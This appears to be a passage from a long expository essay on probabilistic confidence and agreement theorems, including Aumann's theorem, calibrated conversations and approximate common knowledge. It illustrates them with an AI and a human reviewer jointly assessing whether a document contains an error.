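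Continuous quantities are a problem for Cromwell's rule too, because the points on the dial can't all have a positive probability. At most a hundred points can have a probability of 1% or more, at most a million can have one in a million or more, and so on, which leaves nearly all the points with 0. Hájek proves more broadly that every assignment of probabilities gives some genuine possibilities zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value at all. But nobody reads a dial to infinitely many decimal places. If the observer reads it to three, there are about a thousand possible readings, and each can have a positive probability. So Cromwell's rule remains workable for anything a person or an instrument could report.

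### Confidence inside and outside an argument

If the AI follows Cromwell's rule, it might report 99.9999% instead of 100%. Should the reviewer then give the document only a one-in-a-million chance of being sound?

Usually not, because the AI's argument might be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event given that the argument behind it is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the probability that the reviewer wants is

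P(E) = P(E | A) P(A) + P(E | not-A) P(not-A)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument fails, and that in that case an error is as likely as not. Then

P(E) = 0.999999 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.995

so she should be about 99.5% sure. If the AI had reported exactly 100%, the answer would still have been 99.5%. Nearly all of her remaining doubt is about the argument, and the AI cannot remove that doubt by adding nines to its conclusion.

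Ord and his colleagues were mainly interested in catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions catch only some of the serious flaws, so the true rate is probably higher. People make mistakes even in simple arithmetic when lives depend on it. Hospital studies cited in the paper suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Ord and colleagues recommend asking separately whether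 the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. If each has a 99.9% chance of being right given that the ones before it are, the whole argument has a 99.7% chance.

Allowing for mistakes nearly always lowers a reported probability of 99.9999%, because there is almost no room above that figure and a great deal below it. For a report of 60%, it is reasonable to think that a flaw could just as easily mean the figure is too low.

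A reviewer who has a 1% doubt about the AI's argument does not have to add another 1% doubt about her correction, and so on until she has no confidence left, because each further correction needs a reason that the earlier ones did not include. If her 1% already covers every way the argument could fail, subtracting again would count the same failures twice. The same applies if her figure comes from how often the AI's past reports at this level of confidence were right, since that record already includes the reports that were wrong because of a bad argument.

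The reviewer can be much surer if the AI finds a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If the conclusion still has an even chance of being true when both fail, the reviewer can be about 99.995% sure of it. Two arguments that rely on the same misread table would not give this much certainty, because they would fail together.

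So the limit on her confidence depends on how reliable the available arguments are, and that can improve. *Advancing Certainty* argues that methods of gaining knowledge improve the way technology does, and that people should therefore assign more confident probabilities. This is compatible with Ord and colleagues' formula. If better checking reduced the chance of a failed argument from 1% to one in a million, she should take a report of 99.9999% almost at face value.

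However, it would be difficult to show that any method is that reliable. Yudkowsky notes that being 99.9999% sure implies that one could make a million equally risky claims and be wrong about once. He calculates that a person making one claim every 20 seconds, for 16 hours a day, would need about a year to make them all. An AI system could make them much faster, but someone would still have to find out which were true.

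## Must agents who know each other's probabilities agree, and are they then right?

Suppose the reviewer and the AI tell each other their probabilities. She sees that the document reads smoothly and starts at 10%, while the AI sees that the figures clash and starts at 99%. The AI knows she would be at 10% only if the document read smoothly, so it infers that it did and moves to 95%. She infers from the AI's 99% that the figures clash, and also moves to 95%. They now agree without having described any evidence to each other, and 95% is the probability that their combined evidence supports.

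Aumann's theorem guarantees that agents with a common prior agree once their probabilities are common knowledge. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one their combined evidence supports. Two agents can both be 99% sure of a claim even when their combined evidence proves it false.

### Knowing a number and having common knowledge of it

Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, there are four equally likely states, and there is an error in states 1 and 4. The AI can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the reviewer can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. The true state is 1.

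The AI puts the chance of an error at 1/2, and the reviewer puts it at 1/3. She knows the AI's probability because it would be 1/2 in any state. The AI knows hers because it would be 1/3 in both of the states the AI considers possible, 1 and 2. But she doesn't know that the AI knows her probability, because she can't rule out state 3. In state 3, the AI would consider state 4 possible, and in state 4 she would be certain of an error.

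To find out what is common knowledge, start from the true state and add every state that either agent could not rule out there. Do the same from each new state until no more appear, and call the resulting set M. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state in M. In the example, M contains all four states, since state 1 leads to 2 and 3, and state 3 leads to 4. The reviewer's probability is not the same in all of them, so it is not common knowledge. (A weaker condition, common p-belief, asks only for a probability of at least p at each level.)

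If she now announces her probability of 1/3, the AI learns nothing new about the document. But her announcement publicly rules out state 4, so in state 3 the AI's probability would drop to 0. When the AI repeats its probability of 1/2, she can rule out state 3, and her probability rises to 1/2.

### Why common knowledge forces agreement

Aumann's theorem concerns two agents with the same prior P. If it is common knowledge that one gives H probability q and the other gives it probability r, then q = r.

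The proof takes a few lines. M consists of whole cells of the first agent's partition, because we added every state she could not rule out. Call these cells C₁, C₂ and so on. Her probability is common knowledge, so it is q in each of them:

P(H and Cⱼ) = q P(Cⱼ)

Summing over the cells gives P(H and M) = q P(M), so q = P(H | M). M also consists of whole cells of the second agent's partition, so the same steps give r = P(H | M).

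So both agents assign the same probability as an outsider who shared their prior and knew only what was common knowledge between them. Private evidence that has not become common knowledge does not affect the probability they agree on.

The proof uses the same prior P for both agents, so it fails if their priors differ. It also relies on assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. For example, Lederman points out that the agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each updates it by conditioning. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He took this as possible evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence, since each person may suspect the other of systematic bias.

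### How an exchange of numbers reaches agreement

Aumann's theorem does not cover how probabilities become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis gave an answer in 1982, which they summarize in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). If two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible states take turns announcing their current probabilities, they always reach agreement after finitely many announcements.

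Their 1982 example has nine equally likely states, with an error only in states 3 and 4. The AI's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and the reviewer's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1, and the AI speaks first.

| Announcement | Where the speaker would have said something else | States still possible to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI: 1/3 | 0 in states 7, 8 and 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
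| Reviewer: 1/2 | 0 in states 5 and 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| AI: 1/3 | 1 in state 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reviewer: 1/3 | Nowhere | 1, 2, 3 |

The AI says "1/3" twice, but tells the reviewer something different each time. The first time, it would have said 1/3 in state 4 too, because it could not have distinguished that state from 5 and 6. The reviewer's answer of 1/2 then rules out 5 and 6, so in state 4 the AI would now be certain of an error. When the AI repeats 1/3, the reviewer can therefore rule out state 4 and lowers their probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

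In this case their combined evidence also supports 1/3. But the document is in state 1 and has no error, so 1/3 is further from the truth than the prior of 2/9. Neither agent made a mistake, since good evidence can be misleading.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that two perfectly rational agents could begin a conversation with any finite sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 before they agree. In one of their examples, both agents say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. In another, one agent repeats one number and the other repeats a different number, for as many rounds as we like, before they suddenly agree. Someone who has only the transcript therefore cannot conclude from a long disagreement that either agent is unreasonable, or from a short agreement that their probabilities won't change again.

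The exception is when one agent announces a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The other must then agree at once, or one of them is not rational. But an agent who announces 99.9999% can still move to 0.0001% after hearing the reply.

### How long the conversation can take

The number of rounds could in principle grow with the amount the agents know, which would make the result useless for people with a lifetime of evidence. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), showed that it does not. For two agents with a common prior to be within ε of each other, except with probability δ, they need at most

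1 / (ε²δ)

messages. To agree within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes at most 1,000 messages, however much evidence each agent has. Messages of two bits are enough to give a bound of the same order. Each message then reports only whether the speaker's estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation.

The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates. Suppose one agent announces a and the other updates to b. Among all the cases where the first agent says a, the values of b average out to a, because the second agent now has the announcement plus some private evidence. It follows that

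average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)²

If the agents still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than ε²δ. So while they differ this much, each message raises the average square by at least ε²δ, and the average square can never exceed 1.

Aaronson calculates the probability of success from the prior the agents share, so he proves only that both should expect to agree. If their prior is badly wrong about the world, they may be in a case that both thought almost impossible, where the bound guarantees nothing. The calculations are also very demanding. Aaronson gives a procedure that agents with limited computing power could follow, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, and he does not consider it practical.

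### Agreement without the answer

Suppose an AI sees only a figure in a document, and a reviewer sees only the corresponding figure in its source. The document contains an error if the two figures differ. Each figure is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The AI sees a 1 and the reviewer sees a 0, so each puts the chance of an error at 50%. They would have said 50% whatever they saw, so announcing these probabilities reveals nothing. Yet either could settle the question for the other by saying which figure they saw. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this kind of agreement a false consensus.

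The same can happen at high confidence. If the figures can take any of 100 values, all equally likely, both agents are 99% sure of a mismatch, and this is common knowledge. The figures match in one document out of 100, and in that case both agents remain 99% sure of an error that their combined evidence rules out.

These examples depend on exact symmetry. A review on the forum LessWrong of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of two people who each roll a die in private and ask whether they got the same number. With fair dice, each person's probability of a match stays at 1/6. If the six faces have slightly different chances, from 16.4% to 17.0%, each person's probability of a match reveals exactly what they rolled. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that complete failures to pool evidence are rare in this sense. But this only helps if the listener can tell 16.8%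 from 17.0%, and rounding to whole percentages would hide the difference.

Partial failures can happen without such symmetry. The review describes a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chances. It is flipped twice, and two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing whether they saw the same one. If both see heads, each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. After announcing this, they agree on 94%, because they still don't know whether they saw the same flip. If they had also said which flip they saw, they would have agreed on 90% if it was the same one and nearly 99% if it was not, like the listener who hears two reports of 90% based on the same evidence or on different evidence.

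### When agreement does bring accuracy

In the matching example, each figure is worthless alone but decisive when combined with the other. Agreement is more informative when each agent's evidence adds less once the other's is known. Kong and Schoenebeck consider evidence that is independent given the outcome, such as two separate tests of the same claim. They measure how much someone who has heard the agents' conversation could still learn about the outcome from each agent's private evidence. If this is at most ε bits for each of n agents, then all their private evidence together could add at most nε bits. This bound fails for the two figures, since each could add nothing alone but the pair could add a whole bit.

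Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove a similar result from a different condition. They call two agents' signals substitutes if learning one reduces expected squared error by less for someone who already knows the other. This must still hold after any announcements that narrow down what each agent may have seen. If it does, and the average squared difference between the agents' estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate is close to the one they would reach by sharing everything, with an average squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3).

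This guarantee is weak in practice. The theorem guarantees that the agents are typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled estimate only if they are typically within about 0.006 points of each other. The bound covers the worst case, so real agents may do much better, but a reviewer cannot conclude from it that being within a point or two of the AI is close enough.

It is also easy to misjudge which evidence counts as substitutes. When two agents divide up the work, each one's finding can be more valuable to someone who already has the other's. Suppose the figures and the reasoning each contain a mistake in half of all documents, independently, and the AI checks the figures while the reviewer checks the reasoning. Before either looks, the chance of a mistake somewhere is 75%, and a prediction of 75% has an expected squared error of 3/16. The AI's finding alone reduces this to 1/8,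 a gain of 1/16. For someone who already has the reviewer's finding, it reduces the squared error from 1/8 to 0, which is twice the gain, so the theorem does not apply. The agents would still reach the right answer here, because each can infer the other's finding from the other's probability, but they could not count on that in general.

### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

No doctor or reviewer does exact Bayesian updating from a prior shared with a machine. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) instead makes an assumption about track records. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a long series of patients. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, they take turns giving a probability until their probabilities are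 within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

The condition is called conversation calibration. Let p be the speaker's prediction in round k, let p′ be what the other party said just before, and let y be the outcome. For every round k and every pair of values v and v′,

Σ 1[p = v] · 1[p′ = v′] · (v − y) = 0

The sum runs over all patients whose conversation reaches round k, and each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the model then replied 60%, exactly 60% must turn out to have the disease.

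If both parties satisfy this, they agree within ε on all but a share δ of the cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's bound, but it doesn't require a common prior, and the argument is similar. When a calibrated speaker replaces 30% with 60%, the average squared error on those cases falls by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09. As long as more than a share δ of the conversations are unsettled, each round reduces the overall average squared error by more than ε²δ, and that average cannot fall below zero. Longer conversations therefore also make the predictions more accurate.

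Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition automatically. Collina and colleagues also show how to turn any existing model into one that approximately meets it, whoever the other party is. With approximate calibration and enough cases, the bound on the number of rounds doubles, to 2,000 for agreement within 10 points on 90% of cases. This requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, or a billion. These are worst-case limits that allow for an adversary choosing the cases, but the theorem still does not show that a doctor and a model will agree after a few exchanges.

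In another version, the parties exchange only recommended actions. They count as agreeing when each party's own predictions put the other's recommendation within ε of the best available action. This version requires conversation decision calibration, which means that predictions are right on average for each combination of the speaker's recommendation and the other party's last one. The bound on the number of rounds falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 in the example. Agreeing on an action is often easier than agreeing on a probability. The reviewer's threshold for returning a document is 2%, so she and the AI already agree on what to do when her probability is 10% and the AI's is 99%.

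Telling someone what you plan to do can reveal less than telling them your probabilities, and some rules for choosing actions can prevent agreement. *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) describes two detectives with three suspects, A, B and C. Both learned the same rule in police school. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has cleared nobody makes no arrest. One detective has cleared C and plans to arrest A. He would also plan to arrest A if he had cleared B, so his colleague, who has no clues, cannot tell which of the two he cleared and still plans no arrest. They can tell each other their plans forever without agreeing. Apart from ties, this cannot happen if both choose the action with the highest expected value under a common prior, because an action that is best in each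 of several exclusive cases is also best when one does not know which case holds.

### Pooling evidence without sharing it

Conversation calibration does not solve the matching problem. Two parties who always say 50% about the two figures are perfectly calibrated but learn nothing from each other. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ask when exchanging predictions can do as well as a chosen class of rules that use both parties' data.

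After enough rounds, the two parties' joint predictions are about as accurate as the best rule in the class if two conditions hold. The first is a weak learning condition. Whenever some rule in the class predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's data must also do so, if only slightly. The second is a stronger version of conversation calibration. For every pair of latest predictions, each party's own predictions must be at least as accurate as the best rule available from its own data.

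Linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of evidence, satisfy the condition. So Bayesians with a common prior who agree after such an exchange do at least about as well as the best linear rule using all their data, whatever that prior is. This guarantee doesn't help with the two figures, because no linear rule does better there than guessing 50%. It would be more useful for a doctor and a model whose pieces of evidence mostly combine by addition.

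The 2025 paper also shows that a single round may not be enough. In its example, the best prediction from each party's data is linear, and so is the best prediction from all the data, but no way of combining the two parties' first predictions matches the best prediction from all the data. So a manager who receives one probability from an AI and one from a reviewer may be unable to work out what the two would have concluded by replying to each other.

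### What a reviewer or doctor would have to do

To follow Aumann's route, the reviewer would need to work out what the AI must have seen to report each number, and then what it must have inferred from her numbers. *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that people soon get stuck doing this, because they hear that someone's probability is now 70% and have no idea what that implies.

Conversation calibration requires record-keeping instead. If she rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 121 combinations of the AI's prediction and her reply. She needs roughly 100 documents to estimate the error rate for one combination to within about 10 points. Checking her first reply alone would therefore take about 12,000 documents, even if the combinations were equally common. If they exchange only "return" and "approve", there are four combinations, and 400 documents might be enough. In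 either case, she must find out whether each document had an error, including the ones they both approved.

Two agents can sometimes discover, without knowing any outcomes, that they are not both updating correctly from the same prior. Aaronson, drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson, notes that an agent who has just announced a probability should expect the other's reply to equal it on average. Of the 8,000 documents that the reviewer puts at 10%, the AI will reply 95% for 160 and about 8% for the rest, which averages 10%. A jump from 10% to 95% on one document is therefore no cause for concern. But if the AI's replies to her "10%" averaged 30%, they could not both be updating correctly from the same prior.

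People rarely expect to be this persuasive. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Most people in her position would be pleased if he moved to 15%, but if the two were Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%.

The reviewer can often avoid these difficulties by exchanging evidence with the AI directly, as she could with the audit. The doctor has more reason to exchange probabilities, because she may not be able to put her impression of a patient into a form the model can use.

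## What survives when shared knowledge or shared priors are only approximate?

Aumann's theorem assumes that two agents start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities. A reviewer and an AI will rarely meet either condition exactly. For example, the reviewer may think there is a 1% chance that the AI misread her last message, and their priors may differ a little.

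If two agents come close to common knowledge, their probabilities can differ only slightly, although the agents may still be unable to act together. Slightly different priors are usually harmless too. But if both agents learn something they had thought very unlikely, one can become certain that there is an error while the other becomes certain that there is none.

### Being nearly sure what the other agent thinks

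In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with high-probability belief. An agent p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if both agents p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on without end.

Nobody can check an endless list, so Monderer and Samet used an equivalent test. An event E is evident p-belief if, whenever E happens, every agent gives E a probability of at least p. If every agent also gives an event C a probability of at least p whenever E happens, then C is common p-belief whenever E happens.

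Monderer and Samet (1989) proved that if two agents have a common prior and their credences are common p-belief, those credences differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996) lowered the limit to 1 − p in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. When p is 99%, the credences can therefore differ by at most one percentage point.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches this limit. Suppose there are 101 equally likely documents of three kinds. The AI can tell only whether a document is kind 3, and the reviewer can tell only whether it is kind 1.

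| Kind | Documents | Serious error | AI's credence | Reviewer's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0% | 99% |

Suppose the document is of kind 2. The AI is certain of an error because it can rule out kind 3, while the reviewer is only 99% sure. Both think there is a 99% chance that the document is of kind 2, so "the document is of kind 2" is evident 0.99-belief. Whenever it is true, their credences in an error are 100% and 99%, so those credences are common 0.99-belief.

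The proof of the limit adapts the averaging argument behind Aumann's theorem. Let S₁ be the states in which the first agent p-believes E, and S₂ the states in which the second does. Each agent has a single credence r throughout its own set, so r is the probability of the claim H given that set. At least a share p of each set lies in the overlap. If x is the probability of H in the overlap, then for both agents

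p x ≤ r ≤ p x + (1 − p)

Both credences lie in the same interval, which is 1 − p wide.

In this setting, one agent can be certain and the other nearly certain without disagreeing much. But a difference of one percentage point can still affect a decision. In the first section, cancelling the author's contract required a probability above 99.5%, so here the AI would cancel it and the reviewer would not. They could remove the difference by talking, because once the AI announced that it was certain, the reviewer could rule out kind 3.

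### Agreeing without being able to act together

Two agents may nearly agree about a claim and still be unable to act on it together. The economist Ariel Rubinstein made this point in 1989 with his email game. The version below uses simple payoffs.

Suppose a document is posted on two websites, and the AI can withdraw it from one and the reviewer from the other. If the document has an error and both withdraw it, each gains 1. An agent that withdraws it alone, or withdraws it when it has no error, loses 2. An agent that does nothing gets 0. The prior probability of an error is 99%, and only the AI can see whether there is one. If there is, the AI's mail program sends the reviewer a message. Her program automatically confirms receipt, the AI's program confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

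If the error were common knowledge, both could withdraw the document and gain 1. With these messages, neither ever withdraws it if both maximize their expected payoff, no matter how many messages arrive:

- If there is no error, the AI knows this and does nothing.
- If the reviewer has received no message, either there is no error (1%) or the first message was lost (0.99%). It is slightly more likely than not that the AI is doing nothing. Withdrawing would then lose 2 more than half the time and gain at most 1 otherwise, so she does nothing.
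- If the AI has sent a message and received no confirmation, it is slightly more likely that its message was lost than that her confirmation was. She is therefore probably doing nothing, so the AI does nothing either.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who has received one message, then to an AI that has received one confirmation, and so on. Neither the reviewer nor the AI acts, even though the programs send 99 messages on average.

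In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) studies the same pattern of information and shows that the error is never common p-belief for any p of 50% or more. But it satisfies a weaker condition, weak common p-belief, which is due to the economist John Geanakoplos. An event is weak common p-belief if it would be common p-belief when the agents ignored some of their information. Here, if both ignored every message, each would be 99% sure of an error and would know that the other was too.

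Morris shows that approximate agreement requires exactly the weak condition, whereas coordinated action depends on the stronger one. Once the first message has arrived, both agents are certain of the error and agree completely, but neither withdraws the document.

More information can therefore make coordination harder. If the programs sent one message and no confirmations, the error would be common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrived. The AI could withdraw the document with an expected gain of 0.97, and the reviewer could withdraw it on receiving the message. They would succeed with 99% of faulty documents. Most people would probably act after two or three confirmations anyway, but two automated systems that strictly followed the reasoning would not.

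### How noise limits agreement

*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) uses two numbers to measure closeness to common knowledge. Let B be a set of states, and let A be a statement about the agents' credences, such as "the AI's credence is 99% and the reviewer's is 98%".

- δ measures how well each agent can tell whether B has happened. For each agent, some collection of whole cells must match B except for states whose total probability is at most δ times that of B.
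- ε measures how often the statement is wrong. A may be false in at most a share ε of B.

If both conditions hold, A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on B, and the credences that it describes differ by at most

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

provided that 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. With δ and ε both at 1%, the agents can be just under three points apart. In Neeman's example, with B as the documents of kind 2, δ is 1/99 and ε is 0. The formula then allows two points, twice the actual difference.

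This condition is closely related to weak common p-belief, which Morris studied. Weak common 0.99-belief implies (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ = ε = 1/99. Converting back gives only weak common 0.98-belief, so some strength is lost in conversion.

The new definition also covers agents who observe continuous quantities. In such cases, the chance that a credence is exactly 99% is usually zero, so Pawlowitsch and her colleagues let the agents know only the range a credence falls in. If the ranges are common knowledge, they must overlap. For example, the reviewer and the AI could not have common knowledge that the AI is at least 99% sure while she is less than 90% sure.

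Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider two agents who keep telling each other their current probabilities through a noisy channel. If the variance of the noise is at most v, then in the limit

average squared difference ≤ 2 √(v × variance of the claim)

A claim with a prior probability of 20% has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the noise typically moves each number by one percentage point, the formula guarantees only that the two probabilities will typically be within about 9 points of each other. Rounding to whole percentages also adds noise, of at most half a point, which gives a limit of about 6 points. To guarantee a typical difference of one point, the noise would have to be around a hundredth of a point.

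The result holds for any shape of noise, so real differences could be much smaller. But it describes where the agents end up after infinitely many messages, and doesn't estimate how many they need.

### When the priors are slightly different

Now suppose that the reviewer and the AI have real common knowledge of their credences but start from different priors. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how far apart the priors are. For two agents with known priors, the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the priors give any event. A distance of 2% means that the priors differ by at most two percentage points on any event.

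Hellman proves that commonly known credences differ by at most this distance, assuming that common knowledge has not yet ruled out any state. This follows from the averaging argument in the previous section. If an agent's credence in an error is the same in every cell, it must equal her prior probability of an error, so the agents' credences can differ only as much as their priors do.

The difference between agents' original priors may overstate how much they can agree to disagree. In one of Hellman's examples with eight states, one agent starts by giving states 1 to 4 a total probability of 44%, and the other gives them 25%. The first agent then learns whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8}, and the second learns whether it is in {1,2,3,4} or {5,6,7,8}. Each agent then treats the states it still considers possible as equally likely, just as if both had started from the same uniform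 prior. They therefore cannot agree to disagree, even though they began 19 points apart. For this reason, Hellman measures the distance between the closest pair of priors that could have led to the agents' present credences, and shows that further information can only reduce it.

*Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs* (Bach and Perea) describes two agents whose priors are almost identical but who end up in complete disagreement. Suppose the reviewer and the AI both think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a document uses an obsolete format. The AI is certain that any such document would contain an error, and the reviewer is certain that none would, so their priors never differ by more than one in a million. If both then see that the document does use the obsolete format, the AI will be certain that it contains an error, the reviewer will be certain that it doesn't, and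 their disagreement will be common knowledge.

This doesn't contradict Hellman's result, because common knowledge has now ruled out almost everything that the priors agreed about. In general, let d be the largest difference between the priors on any event, and let M be the set of states that common knowledge leaves open. Then commonly known credences differ by at most

d / P(M)

where P(M) is the larger of the two agents' prior probabilities for M. If the priors differ by at most one point and M had a 50% chance, the credences are within two points of each other. If M had only a 1% chance, they can be anything.

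Bach and Perea conclude that this considerably weakens Aumann's theorem, because unlikely events can matter as much as likely ones. The formula supports the narrower conclusion that two agents with similar priors can expect to agree closely about ordinary documents, but a long record of such agreement is little evidence that they will agree about a document that surprises them both.

### Sharing a certainty that turns out to be false

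The problem is worse if both agents gave the surprise a probability of exactly zero. If the reviewer and the AI are both certain that a reference table has no misprints and then find one, even identical priors don't determine what they should believe next.

One solution is to give each agent a ranked list of priors, known as a lexicographic belief. The agent uses the first prior on the list that gives nonzero probability to what she has learned. Bach and Perea prove that Aumann's theorem still holds if the agents' lists are identical. If the lists differ at any level, some possible information would leave the agents with different credences that are common knowledge. Even a slight difference between the lists can leave one agent at 100% and the other at 0%.

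Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, take a different approach. They start with what each agent would believe given each piece of information it might receive, including information that it currently gives no chance. These conditional probabilities must fit together. If F is part of G and E is part of F, then

P(E given G) = P(F given G) × P(E given F)

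The theorem can hold without a shared prior if each agent is certain of its own credences, anything an agent is certain of counts as part of its information, and the agents would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Under these conditions, if their credences are common certainty (the same endless hierarchy as common knowledge, but with probability 1 in place of knowledge), the credences must be equal.

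Their example shows why certainty has to count as information. Suppose a document is either sound or has exactly one of three faults, a, b or c. Both agents start out certain that it is sound. The AI then learns that the fault is b or c, and becomes certain that it is b. The reviewer learns only that the document has a fault, and becomes certain that it is c. It is then common certainty that the AI gives fault b a probability of 100% and the reviewer gives it 0%, even though they started with the same prior.

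We can see where the reviewer and the AI disagree if we count certainty as information. The reviewer is certain of c, so she is also certain of "b or c", which is exactly what the AI learned. Given that information, the AI expects b and she expects c, so the condition about shared information fails.

Exact certainty therefore gives two agents less protection here than near certainty would. If they shared a prior that gave each fault even a one-in-a-billion chance, that prior would determine how likely b and c were relative to each other once a fault appeared. Agents that share a credence of exactly 1 must also agree on what to believe if they turn out to be wrong.

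### How much communication does agreement require?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree without a common prior. In his framework, N agents must, with high probability, agree to within ε on the expected score for each of M tasks, which could represent different human values. D is the number of possible states for a task, and ν is the distance between the agents' priors. Unlike Hellman, Nayebi does not divide this distance by the number of agents.

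He proves that in the hardest cases, the number of bits must be at least of the following order.

| Method of communication | Bits required |
|---|---|
| Any method | M N² log(1/ε) |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs less than half as far apart as their priors | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Methods that first build a common prior, with each bit changing likelihoods by a limited factor | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

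The first bound grows because of the number of tasks and the number of pairs of agents, not because the agents' priors differ. The hard case behind this bound has a common prior in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper.

The priors matter much more in the last row, where the agents have to reconcile their beliefs state by state. With 10,000 states and a prior distance of 0.1, Dν is 1,000, while log(1/ε) is less than 7 at a tolerance of one point. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement and uses on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

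He concludes that encoding all human values in AI systems is intractable, and that people should agree on a small set of values first. The general bound supports this only if the number of tasks is enormous. For ten agents, 100 tasks and a tolerance of one point, the formula in the first row gives about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, ignoring the unknown constant. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, under the post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, one participant argues that training on large amounts of text doesn't avoid the bound, because the system has to acquire the same bits then. Another replies that 30 trillion words or word fragments already contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others.

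Limited computing power could be a bigger obstacle. Nayebi considers agents that estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. For two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose tolerances, his upper bound on the time they need to agree has more than ten trillion digits. This is only an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take that long. He also proves that procedures of this kind can need at least about 1/ν samples before the first message when the priors are ν apart, or a million samples if they are a millionth apart. The calibrated conversations described in the previous section avoid this sampling by relying on records of past outcomes.

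People and AI systems are not perfect Bayesians, as Nayebi acknowledges. He replies that he is studying the best case, and that a task requiring too many resources for ideal agents will require at least as many for real ones. That is a good defence of his lower bounds but not of the positive results, because a proof that ideal agents would agree gives no assurance that a reviewer and an AI will.

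### Do these theorems apply to real agents?

Lederman mainly objects to the unstated assumptions of Aumann's theorem. These include common knowledge of three things: which prior the agents share, that each agent learns only truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. He argues that weakening any one of these assumptions in natural ways allows people with a common prior to agree to disagree.

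Suppose the reviewer and the AI both start at 20%, but she wrongly believes that the AI started at 98%. When it reports 99%, she infers that it found only weak evidence, enough to double the odds, and moves to about 34%. The AI's evidence was in fact much stronger, so it stays at 99%. Neither will change their estimate, however many times they exchange these numbers.

The approximate theorems answer only part of this objection. Neeman's limit still assumes a common prior and correct conditioning. Nayebi drops the common prior, but his agents still have common knowledge of how each agent's information divides the possible states. If the reviewer is wrong about what the AI could have seen, she can misread its reports in Nayebi's framework too.

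The philosopher John Collins raises a related problem in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*. People have to update on what they believe, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. Suppose the AI misreads a digit and becomes certain that two figures don't match, while the reviewer is certain that they do. With the probabilities from the first section, the AI is 99% sure there is an error and the reviewer is 11% sure. Each thinks the other has misread the page, so neither learns anything from the other's number.

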